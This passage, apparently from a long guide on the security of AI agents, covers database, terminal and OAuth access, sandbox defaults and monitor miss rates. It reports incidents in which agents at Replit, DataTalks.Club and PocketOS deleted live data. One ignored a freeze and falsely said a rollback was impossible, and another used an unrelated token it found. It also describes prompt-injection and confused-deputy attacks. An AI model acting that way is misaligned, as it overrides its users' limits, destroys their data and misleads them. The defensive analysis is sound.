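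Supabase accepted the broader criticism. It had tried surrounding query results with warnings to the model, and had experimented with using other models to look for dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live records of a working service), and to use a development database or an anonymised copy instead. Even in the worst case, the agent then can't expose private records, but this doesn't help the shop manager, who needs answers about real orders.

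### The Replit deletion

Supabase also acknowledged that many people who build software by instructing an agent have no separate development database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was in this position in July 2025, when he was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* explains that the app used a single database for testing and live data, and that the team hadn't realised this.

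After nine days of work, the agent deleted the database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by his own account, told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make any. The freeze was only an instruction to the model. SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze in Replit, and the agent kept the same access to the database throughout.

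According to SaaStr, the deletion came after some of the agent's queries returned nothing. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had panicked. A model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true, so the answer is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data, and SaaStr calls the recovery successful, but none of these accounts gives the number of restored records. If Lemkin had believed the false answer and given up, it could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

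The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* questions parts of the story, pointing out that Lemkin didn't publish the full sequence of prompts, that "production" overstates the status of a quickly built project, and that Replit's introductory guide already described the rollback. These objections are fair, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) adds that Masad offered Lemkin a refund.

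Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent can't modify the production database and can read it only through a replica, a copy that accepts no changes. This restriction would have prevented the July deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction. It does much less to prevent disclosure, because the replica still contains the live records.

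The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the structural changes from the development database to the production one. If the agent has removed a column during development, publishing can erase the live data in that column. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who approves without reading the warning can still lose live data.

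Replit users can by default restore their production database to any second in the previous seven days, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. Restoring replaces the live data, so the user loses whatever customers have added since that moment. But in the PocketOS case, lifeof_jer reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that one call deleted the backups along with the database.

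### The worst outcome of four database logins

The table covers the four logins from the earlier shop example. The assumptions are that the shop runs its own PostgreSQL server, that only staff see the agent's answers, and that the agent has no other grant.

| Grant | What it allows | Worst if mistaken | Worst if misled | Worst if compromised | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login for two views | Reading order dates and stock levels | The agent miscounts and the manager orders the wrong stock | Almost nothing, because dates and numbers leave no room for planted instructions | The attacker copies the figures and slows the shop with heavy queries | Normal service, but copied figures stay copied |
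| Read-only login | Reading every table | The agent shows private records to staff who shouldn't see them, or slows the shop with a bad query | The agent gives staff an attacker's bank details for a refund | The attacker copies every record and uses any tokens stored with them | The shop can cancel the tokens, but not take back the records |
| Read-write login | Also adding, changing and deleting records | The agent changes every order instead of one | The agent copies private records into a ticket the attacker can read, then deletes the originals | The attacker copies everything and quietly alters payment details | Deleted or altered records, if someone notices while a good backup still exists, but nothing disclosed |
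| Superuser login | Everything in the database, and running programs on its host | The agent deletes the database and any backups on the same computer | The agent starts an attacker's program on the host, which copies the whole database and then wipes it | The attacker controls the host and uses any credentials stored there to enter other systems | Only data with a copy on a system the host can't change, and nothing disclosed |

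## Access to a terminal

A PostgreSQL superuser login is dangerous largely because it lets someone start programs on the database's computer. A terminal tool lets an agent start programs directly. The agent sends a command such as `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The host passes the command to a shell, which starts the program under the user's account.

Unlike the file server with its 14 tools, a terminal has no fixed list of effects, because an agent can use it to run any program on the computer, including new ones it writes. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. The agent can therefore do anything the user's account can, unless something outside the terminal restricts it.

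Developers accept this because an agent that can run code can also check its own work. It runs the tests, reads the errors, changes the code and tries again.

### What a shell inherits

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a booking website. The agent needs the project folder and a few programs, but the developer's shell gives access to much more.

The agent's commands can open every file the developer can, including the keys and private records in the home directory. They also inherit the shell's environment variables, where developers often store passwords and tokens so that their programs can log in automatically.

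Many command-line tools also stay logged in. The tools for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and GitHub's `gh`, save a token after the first login. An agent can run these tools without finding or reading the token, and the service treats the request as the developer's own. SSH works similarly. A helper program often keeps the developer's key unlocked, so a command can log in to other machines without a password.

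Package managers such as npm download code written by strangers, and some packages run a script as soon as they are installed. An agent that gets a package's name slightly wrong may therefore run an attacker's program. If the developer is logged in to the registry, the agent may also be able to publish packages under the developer's name.

An agent can also use the shell to connect to whatever the computer can reach on the local network. In an office, that might include shared storage, test databases and internal web pages, some of which are open to any machine on the network.

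### Administrator rights and container services

An ordinary account usually can't read other people's private files, replace parts of the operating system or turn off security software. An administrator account can do all of this, and can also alter the logs that would show what happened.

On Linux and macOS, `sudo` runs a command as the administrator, normally after asking for a password. The password request protects the computer only if the agent can't get past it. Some developers switch the request off, and on rented servers the main account often has administrator rights from the start.

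A user who is allowed to send instructions to a container service can have most of an administrator's power, even without the password. Docker, the best-known such service, normally runs with administrator rights on Linux and can give a new container access to any folder on the machine. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control channel effectively gives access to the whole host system. A container can protect the computer from an agent inside it only if the agent can't tell Docker what to start.

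### Why a list of allowed commands is a weak limit

Most coding agents let the user approve some commands in advance. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(npm test *)` allows the agent to run the tests with any options. Claude Code compares the text of each command with the rules before running it. If a line joins several commands, it checks each one separately.

A command's text is often a poor guide to what it will do, because many ordinary programs can start others. `find` searches for files, but it can also delete them or run a command on each one. Git has an option that makes it run a program the caller names. Some tools, such as `devbox run`, exist only to start other programs in a prepared environment. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing `devbox run` followed by anything also allows a command that deletes the project.

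Claude Code catches some of these cases. For example, it asks the user before `find` deletes anything, even if a rule allows `find`. But no host can catch them all. Even `npm test` runs whatever commands the project's settings specify, and an agent that can edit the project can change those settings.

Lists of forbidden commands have a worse weakness, because a harmful command that no deny rule matches may run. An allow rule that fails to match a harmless command only causes an unnecessary prompt. A deny rule against `git push`, which uploads code, stops the usual form of the command but misses some others. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

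It is hard to stop data from leaving by banning commands. A user can forbid `curl`, a common program for transferring data, but an agent can also send data with Git, a package manager or any programming language.

Users' allow rules are often very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a language such as Python to run any program, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share who had in effect allowed everything could be about 48% or about 24%.

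Rules are still useful against mistakes, because an agent that wrongly decides to upload its work will probably use the ordinary command. They also have an advantage in large organisations. The University of Vermont tells its staff that users can't override an administrator's deny rule but can widen the set of files that sandboxed commands may read.

### How a sandbox limits a command

A sandbox restricts what a process can do while it runs, however the agent worded the command. Suppose the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic documented it in October 2026, and asks again for the booking site's tests.

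The operating system starts `npm test` inside the sandbox. The tests start other programs, which inherit the same limits, as does anything they start. If the agent has changed the test settings to run a different program, that program also runs inside the sandbox.

The programs can write to the project folder, a folder for temporary files and any other folders the developer has added. But the sandbox blocks changes to certain project files when those changes would take effect outside the sandbox. These files include Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically.

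Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code or Codex can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published on 18 November 2026, explains that compilers and other build tools need libraries and settings from outside the project, so a stricter limit would break many ordinary jobs. Claude Code lets the developer block particular files, but it has no built-in list of credentials to block.

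A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination against a list of allowed destinations. In Claude Code, the list starts empty. In Manual mode, the user gets a prompt when a command first tries to reach a new destination, and answering "Yes" allows that destination for the rest of the session. NVIDIA's security team considers this kind of approval inadequate and recommends asking every time.

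Many database programs ignore the proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox. This is safe but inconvenient, so developers may run these programs outside it.

NVIDIA's team considers it mandatory to block connections to arbitrary addresses, writes outside the project, and changes to configuration files anywhere. It recommends blocking reads outside the project but doesn't require it. This ranking is reasonable if network access is tightly limited, because a misled agent then can't send a stolen key directly to the attacker. Blocking reads becomes much more important if network access is fairly open.

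#### What stays outside

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If a developer turns on the sandbox and also installs an MCP file server, the sandbox restricts only one of the agent's ways to reach the disk.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, the agent may ask to run it again without them. In Manual mode the user decides, but a command that matches an existing allow rule runs without a prompt. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. The user can turn off both behaviours.

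To cover everything, Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container or a similar boundary. After the task, the user can delete the container, along with any program the agent left running in it.

How much a container protects depends on what is inside it. E2B, which rents out disposable sandboxes, says an agent in one can't access the user's computer, local files or credentials. But its set-up for the coding agent Grok Build puts a key for the model service inside the sandbox and allows internet access by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

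Codex's cloud version handles secrets more carefully. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, it has network access and any secrets the user has supplied while it installs the software the project needs. It then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

### What an agent can still do inside a sandbox

An agent must be able to change the project, so it can also ruin it, though how much damage it can do varies by product. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, which protects the project's local history. Claude Code protects only parts of that folder, so an agent can save new versions without leaving the sandbox, but a bad command could destroy the history.

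Any agent that can write to a project folder can also leave harmful code there that runs later, outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of a code-formatting package stored with the project, which an editor may run every time the user saves a file. Git often ignores the folder that holds such packages, so a user who reviews the agent's changes might never see a change to the package.

Credentials remain a problem if a command can both read them and reach the service they belong to. Claude Code can hide a credential by giving the command a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved addresses. This stops the agent from copying the credential and an attacker from stealing it, but the agent can still use it. A token that can delete a live database therefore remains dangerous if the database's address is approved.

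An agent can also leak data through an allowed address. If a developer allows `github.com` so that the agent can download code, a misled agent may be able to upload private code to someone else's project there. Anthropic warns of this risk. Its proxy normally checks the destination's name without reading the encrypted contents, so it can't distinguish a legitimate download from an upload of stolen code.

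### The defaults of the main coding agents

Few people change every setting, so the defaults matter a great deal. The table describes agents running on the user's own computer, as documented on the dates shown.

| Agent and date | What runs without asking the user | Sandbox for commands | Network for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October and November 2026 | Most reading, edits to the project, and other actions that a second model approves | Off | Open, but the second model reviews commands that use it |
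| Codex, June and November 2026 | Reading, edits to the project, and commands that work inside the sandbox | On | Closed |
| Cursor, now Grok Build, 24 November 2026 | Commands inside the sandbox, actions on the user's list, and others that a second model approves | On for commands that can work in it | Open to nearly 100 built-in addresses |
| Gemini CLI, June 2026 | Reading and other low-impact actions | Off, unless the user has chosen to approve everything | Open |

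Claude Code used to ask the user about most commands by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. By 24 November, it was the starting mode in current terminal and VS Code versions on every plan, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. In auto mode, a second model checks each action that isn't plainly harmless. It is meant to block actions such as downloading code and immediately running it, or mass deletions in cloud storage.

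Anything the second model wrongly approves still runs with the user's full rights. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the second model by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The model missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find the model's weak points, so the model probably misses a smaller share of ordinary mistakes.

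Codex relies more on the operating system to limit what the agent can do. The agent can work freely in the project but has to ask before it writes elsewhere or uses the network. In June, OpenAI's documentation recommended read-only access for folders without version control, because they have no history to go back to. Users can remove the limits with the `:danger-full-access` setting, described in OpenAI's *Permissions*. OpenAI requires its own staff to keep Codex in a sandbox when they use it for work.

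Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Grok Build kept Cursor's agent software, so the settings described in Cursor's *Run Modes* (24 November 2026) probably still apply. The default setting, Auto-review, dates from 29 May. It runs commands in a sandbox where possible and has a second model review those that need more access.

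Cursor's default network mode allows access to a built-in list of addresses, including `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and some used for cloud storage, although Cursor describes access as blocked by default and then opened by the network mode. Sandboxed commands can also read most files outside the project by default. With these settings, a misled agent may be able to read a private key and send it out without leaving the sandbox. Since 1 October, users have been able to limit reading to the project, which would prevent much of this.

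Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal, asks the user by default before it writes a file or runs a shell command, according to Google's *Core concepts*. It also has a mode called YOLO that never asks. According to a June comparison by Inventive HQ, the sandbox turns on with YOLO mode. In the default mode, a command that the user approves therefore runs with the user's normal access to files and the network.

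Default safeguards don't protect users who turn them off. Anthropic reported that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, although that was before auto mode became the default.

### The deletion of DataTalks.Club's course platform

A loss in February 2026 shows how much damage a single terminal command can do. Engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a new website to AWS. The same account held DataTalks.Club's course platform, with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

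Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a command-line tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform records what it manages in a state file. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he put the new site in the same Terraform set-up as the platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev started work on a new computer and forgot that the state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

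While it was doing so, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish, and he let the agent run it because he thought it would remove only the duplicates.

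The command deleted the database, the servers and the network around them. It also deleted the automated backups, or at least every copy that Grigorev could see. The missing state file led to the duplicates, but the live platform was deleted because the old state file was restored at the wrong moment. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, which was only part of the cause.

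A list of allowed commands would have done little to distinguish the two cases, because `terraform destroy` is the same command whether the state file lists a few duplicate resources or the business's entire infrastructure. The agent could delete the live database and its backups because its login permitted it and the state file covered them.

Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS found a backup that wasn't visible in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Without the backup, the older courses' records might have been lost permanently, a possibility he had been preparing for.

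A sandbox around the project folder wouldn't have prevented this, because the damage happened at AWS. Blocking network access would have stopped the command, but Grigorev wanted the agent to work on AWS, so he would probably have allowed the connection. On a Mac, Terraform can also fail in the sandbox when it checks a secure connection. One fix Anthropic suggests is to run it outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access and stored credentials.

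Claude Code's auto mode now blocks `terraform destroy` by default, although a user can clear the block by specifically approving the action. The block would have given Grigorev another chance to check, but he might have approved the command anyway because he believed it was safe.

A login without permission to delete the platform would have prevented the loss, whatever Grigorev believed. He instead turned on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete the database until someone switches it off. He notes that a command can do this. He also set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, began testing daily that they could be restored, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

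### The worst outcome of four terminal grants

The disposable container in this table has open internet access, a copy of the project and no credentials except a key for the agent's own model. The sandboxed project uses Codex's November 2026 defaults, so commands can read most of the computer but can write only to the project and can't use the network. The other two rows describe a developer's computer with no sandbox, where the developer is logged in to a live cloud service. The agent has been given no other access.

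| Grant | What it allows | Worst if mistaken | Worst if misled | Worst if compromised | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable container | Running any program on a copy of the project | The agent ruins the copy | The agent sends the project to the attacker and adds code that steals the user's files when the user runs it elsewhere | The attacker does the same, runs up charges on the model key and attacks other systems from the container | The original project and the key, but nothing disclosed |
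| Sandboxed project | Reading most of the computer and changing the project, without a network | The agent deletes work that the user hadn't saved in the project's history | The agent adds code that steals or wipes the user's files when the user runs the project | The attacker adds the same code without having to get past the model | Files with a copy that the user's account can't change, but nothing disclosed |
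| Ordinary account | Everything the developer can do, including through logged-in tools | The agent deletes the live service and its backups | The agent sends out private files and keys, then wipes the computer and the live service | The attacker copies everything, enters other machines and publishes harmful packages under the developer's name | Accounts, and data with a copy that the developer's logins can't delete, but nothing disclosed |
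| Administrator account | Also changing the operating system and every other user's files | The agent deletes the live service and makes the computer unusable for everyone | The agent installs an attacker's program with full rights over the computer | The attacker also copies other users' files, turns off security software and alters the logs | The computer, after someone wipes and reinstalls it, and data with a copy out of reach, but nothing disclosed |

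## Access to remote services

An agent wiped DataTalks.Club's course platform on Amazon's servers using a login from an engineer's laptop. With the right credential, an agent can do this kind of harm without a terminal, because it can also reach email, code, chat, files, payments and cloud servers through an MCP server or a connector in its host.

### Keys, tokens and OAuth sign-in

An API key is a long random string that a service uses to identify which account a program belongs to. The key's owner copies it into the program's settings. Many keys give the program all the account's rights and keep working until someone deletes them. A personal access token works similarly but belongs to one person, who can often choose what it gives access to.

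OAuth is a standard that lets users give an application limited access to their accounts without telling it their passwords. The user signs in on the service's own website and approves the request, and the service then issues a token to the application.

The harm someone can do with a token depends on its scope, its audience (the service that should accept it) and when it expires. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them, so a thief who copies one can use it just as its owner could.

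### From the consent screen to a tool call

Suppose a developer wants an agent in a code editor to find out why a booking website won't start. The site runs on Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, so the developer adds the address of Railway's MCP server to the editor.

The client's first request has no token, so the server refuses it. According to Railway, the refusal points to a public document that gives the address where the client can ask for access. The client registers itself there and opens the developer's browser. It also creates a one-off secret for later use.

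The developer signs in on Railway's page, so the host never handles the password. A consent screen shows the application's name and the permissions it requests. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin access to a workspace (a team's shared area), and similar levels for a single project. The developer also picks which workspaces or projects to share, and the token works only on those. Viewer access to the booking site's project is probably enough for this job.

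After the developer approves, Railway sends the browser back to the client with a code that works only once. The client exchanges the code for an access token, using the one-off secret to prove that it started the process, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. The example token in Railway's *Login and tokens* lasts one hour. An application that needs longer access can ask for a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again.

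The model then calls a tool that reads the site's logs, and the client attaches the token, which normally never enters the model's context. Railway checks that the token is valid and covers this project and operation, then returns the logs.

The host could have hidden the tool or asked the developer first, but it couldn't have made Railway accept a call outside the token's scope. Railway also limits the token to the user's own role, so a member who approves a request for admin access still gives the application only member access. The host's limits apply only to calls made through the host. If malicious code copies the token and sends requests straight to Railway, no approval prompt appears and only Railway's checks apply.

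The developer can withdraw the grant on Railway's website. Refresh tokens then stop working at once, but an access token already in use can keep working for up to an hour, long enough for an agent to make hundreds of calls.

Railway may skip the consent screen if the user has already approved the application with the same or broader scopes, even if the user now wants to share fewer projects. The application can request that Railway show the screen every time.

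Attackers can exploit consent that a user has already given. Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers connect many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. The protocol's security guidance describes a "confused deputy" attack on a user who has approved that identity before and still has a cookie from the approval. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that can be exchanged for an access token. To prevent this, the guidance requires such servers to show their own consent page for each new client and to send codes only to the exact address that the client registered.

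### What common scopes allow

Services divide up their permissions in different ways. The table gives one widely used service of each kind.

| Service | A narrow, useful grant | A common broad grant | What nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (Gmail) | `gmail.readonly` to read, or `gmail.send` to send without reading | `https://mail.google.com/`, which allows everything, including permanent deletion | A sent message |
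| Code hosting (GitHub) | A fine-grained token that reads one repository | A classic token with the `repo` scope, which reads and changes all the user's repositories | A published secret |
| Team chat (Slack) | A bot that reads the public channels it belongs to | A user token that reads private conversations and posts as the user | A message that colleagues have read |
| File storage (Google Drive) | `drive.file`, for files the application creates or the user picks for it | `drive`, for every file | A private file that a stranger has downloaded |
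| Payments (Stripe) | A restricted key that only reads payments | A secret key that allows every operation | A payout that the recipient has spent |
| Cloud infrastructure (AWS) | A role that reads one storage area | The ready-made `AdministratorAccess` policy | The deletion of data that has no other copy |

The available scopes don't always match what a user wants. Many people want an agent to draft emails that they send themselves, but Gmail's scope for managing drafts, `gmail.compose`, also permits sending. The user has to rely on the host to withhold the sending tool or ask before using it.

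GitHub's classic tokens have a similar gap, because a single scope covers both reading and changing private code. The newer fine-grained tokens separate the two and can be limited to repositories the user selects. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Railway's own build system fetched a customer's code from GitHub with a read-only token for a single repository.

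Cloud permissions can be very precise. An AWS policy can name individual operations and resources, so an administrator can let an agent restart one server without letting it delete any. Writing such a policy takes time, and a mistake in it usually makes a task fail. This makes it tempting to use the ready-made administrator policy, which grants full access.

Even a narrow scope often doesn't restrict the details that make an action harmful. `gmail.send` doesn't limit who receives the messages, and a Stripe key that can issue refunds can refund every customer.

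Most of the irreversible acts in the table involve other people, because an agent's owner can't make a recipient forget a message. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an attack from OpenAI's security testing, in which a planted email told an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The user could send a second email to explain, but couldn't take back the first. If a password or key is published, the owner has to replace it rather than just delete it from the page, because someone may already have copied it.

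### Personal agents that send email and shop

Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, are personal agents that keep working between conversations. In December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they were available worldwide to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. A user can connect email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud, add files from Google Drive, and choose from more than 10,000 plugins. Each dot also has a cloud computer with a web browser, which it can use on sites that have no plugin.

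OAuth scopes largely don't limit what an agent does through a browser. With the user's approval, a dot can sign in to a website with a saved password, and Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that the password stays hidden from the model. But an ordinary website then treats the dot as the user, so unless OpenAI's own rules stop it, the dot can do anything the user could do there, such as change a delivery address or close the account.

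ChatGPT Wallet puts tighter limits on payments. The user approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan, and the shop receives a payment token instead of the card number, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). A misled agent therefore can't spend through the Wallet without the user's approval.

Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points out that a dot can also pay with a card the user has saved on a shop's website. These purchases still need approval, but the Wallet's biometric check doesn't seem to cover them. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* reports that OpenAI also plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance. That would save time, but a dot could then spend money without anyone checking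 each order.

OpenAI's dots can look for useful information before the user asks for anything. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* explains that the tools they use for this research can't directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser, and that users can't loosen the restriction. This limit is sensible, but it comes from OpenAI's choice of tools. The access tokens used by those tools may still allow sending and editing, because a dot needs those rights for the work its user assigns.

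A host can also request broader access than the service requires. Google Drive has a read-only scope, but Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reported in October that OpenAI's assistant dots didn't accept read-only access to cloud drives. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, conceded that the company needed to build much finer controls. He also said that users had criticised the cautious early settings because dots kept asking for permission. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* advises people to limit an agent to the data its task needs, but they can't fully do this if the product doesn't offer narrower access.

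Search Engine Journal notes that dots share plugin permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, so a mailbox connected for one of them is open to the others. Disconnecting the mailbox stops new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved in its memory. At launch, users couldn't view or edit individual memories. They could only erase them all by resetting the dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks.

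### MCP's guidance on asking for fewer scopes

MCP's security guidance recommends starting with few permissions and adding others as the work requires. The client first gets a token for low-risk operations, such as listing and reading files. If the agent then tries to delete a file, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The client sends the user back to the consent screen to approve that scope, a process MCP calls step-up authorization.

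Granting an agent the right to delete only when it needs it limits what a thief can do with a token stolen earlier. An investigator can also use the server's log to find out when the agent gained that right. The server can request only the missing scope or include related ones that agents often need next. Requesting several at once reduces interruptions but makes the token broader.

The client needs to know which scopes to request at the start. The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 specification recommends that servers name them in their first refusal, but doesn't require it. If the server names none, the client is supposed to request every scope in a published list called `scopes_supported`.

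Suppose a storage service lists four scopes: read, write, delete and administer. A user wants a summary of one document, but the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, so the client asks for all four. If the user approves, the agent has administrator access for a job that only requires reading, and one instruction planted in the document could lead it to delete everything else.

According to the guidance, the reason for this fallback is that MCP clients are general-purpose programs that usually lack the information to choose among a particular service's scopes. Asking for all of them leaves the decision to the authorization server, which issues the token, and to the user at the consent screen.

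A code editor that works with thousands of servers can't interpret every server's scopes. The user may not understand them either, and some consent screens only let the user accept or refuse the whole list. According to the same guidance, users abandon requests with too many scopes. Others probably approve them to get on with their work. The guidance also says the fallback follows the principle of least privilege, but that is true only if the user or the authorization server removes scopes from the list.

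The fallback does much less harm if the list is short. In MCP, `scopes_supported` is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, and the guidance lists publishing every possible scope there as a common mistake. The mistake is easy to make because a different OAuth document has a field with the same name, where a service may list everything it offers. Railway, for example, generates that list from its server's current set of scopes, which includes admin access. If a developer copied such a list into the document MCP clients read, those clients would request admin access by default. Naming the right scopes in the first refusal avoids the problem.

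One weakness of step-up authorization, even when the server names its scopes properly, is that the token's scope tends to grow. When the client asks for a new scope, it should also ask again for the earlier ones, so that the agent doesn't lose access partway through its work. As a result, an agent that needed to delete one file may still be able to delete files days later.

WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that tries to delete a live database three hours after its user granted an admin scope. The scope permits the deletion, so the request proceeds. Under MCP's authorization rules, the server has no standard way to require fresh confirmation from a person. It could ask the user through MCP's elicitation feature, but only if the host supports it.

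Some software also doesn't handle step-up requests properly. WunderGraph, an API software company, tested them with the official TypeScript example client and concluded in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* that the problem wasn't solved yet. In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that OpenAI's instructions for app developers don't match MCP's rules on asking for more scopes.

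### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

An MCP server often connects an agent to another service. For example, a calendar server might receive the agent's call and then contact the company that stores the calendar. To save work, a developer could have the client send a token meant for the calendar company and have the server forward it. MCP forbids this practice, which is called token passthrough. The server must accept only tokens issued for the server itself, and it should use a separate token to contact the calendar company.

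A server that doesn't check a token's audience may accept one stolen from an unrelated service. Passthrough also lets a client get around the MCP server's limits, such as a cap on requests, by sending the same token straight to the calendar company. It makes investigations harder too, because the calendar company's log may attribute a request to the wrong program, and the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart.

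With separate tokens, a compromised MCP server can still do harm because it holds tokens for its users' calendars, but the tokens its clients send it won't work at other services.

An attack on Railway in October 2026 shows the danger of accepting a credential outside its intended purpose, although the systems involved were Railway's own build servers. Cooper and colleagues report that an attacker partly escaped from an isolated build and found a credential the servers used. Railway meant the credential only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client. The attacker could then read records of other builds, including some passwords and keys supplied by customers.

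The attacker then exploited other flaws, so the scheduling system's mistake explains only part of the loss. In the end, the attacker decrypted secrets from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Build records of this kind also contained the read-only GitHub tokens mentioned earlier. Each token would have let someone copy one repository but not change it, and Railway found no sign that the attacker had downloaded customers' repositories.

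### The PocketOS deletion

Six months before that attack, PocketOS, one of Railway's customers, lost a live database because an agent found a token with far more access than its purpose required. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 do a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing changes.

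The agent ran into a credential that didn't match. According to Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services and didn't know it could also delete data.

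The agent used it to send a single request, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, so the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest businesses on the platform were still paying for PocketOS but no longer had accounts in its restored database.

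When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken its safety rules and had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, like the one from Replit's agent, is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The rule it quoted forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and didn't mention cloud storage. Crane concludes that services themselves have to enforce such limits.

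#### Whether Railway's tokens had scopes

Crane writes that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or one project, down to a single environment. Crane's token was an account token, the broadest kind, which works on everything in the user's account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

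Both accounts are partly right. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the loss. But Railway's narrower tokens limit where a program can act, and it lists no token type limited to particular operations, such as changing web addresses. If Crane had needed to change the live service's addresses, a project token for the live environment might have allowed the same deletion.

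Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News in a statement that the agent was a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a fully permissioned token (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). By Crane's account, nobody had deliberately given the agent that token, but it was still part of the agent's authority.

#### The recovery and the conflicting reports

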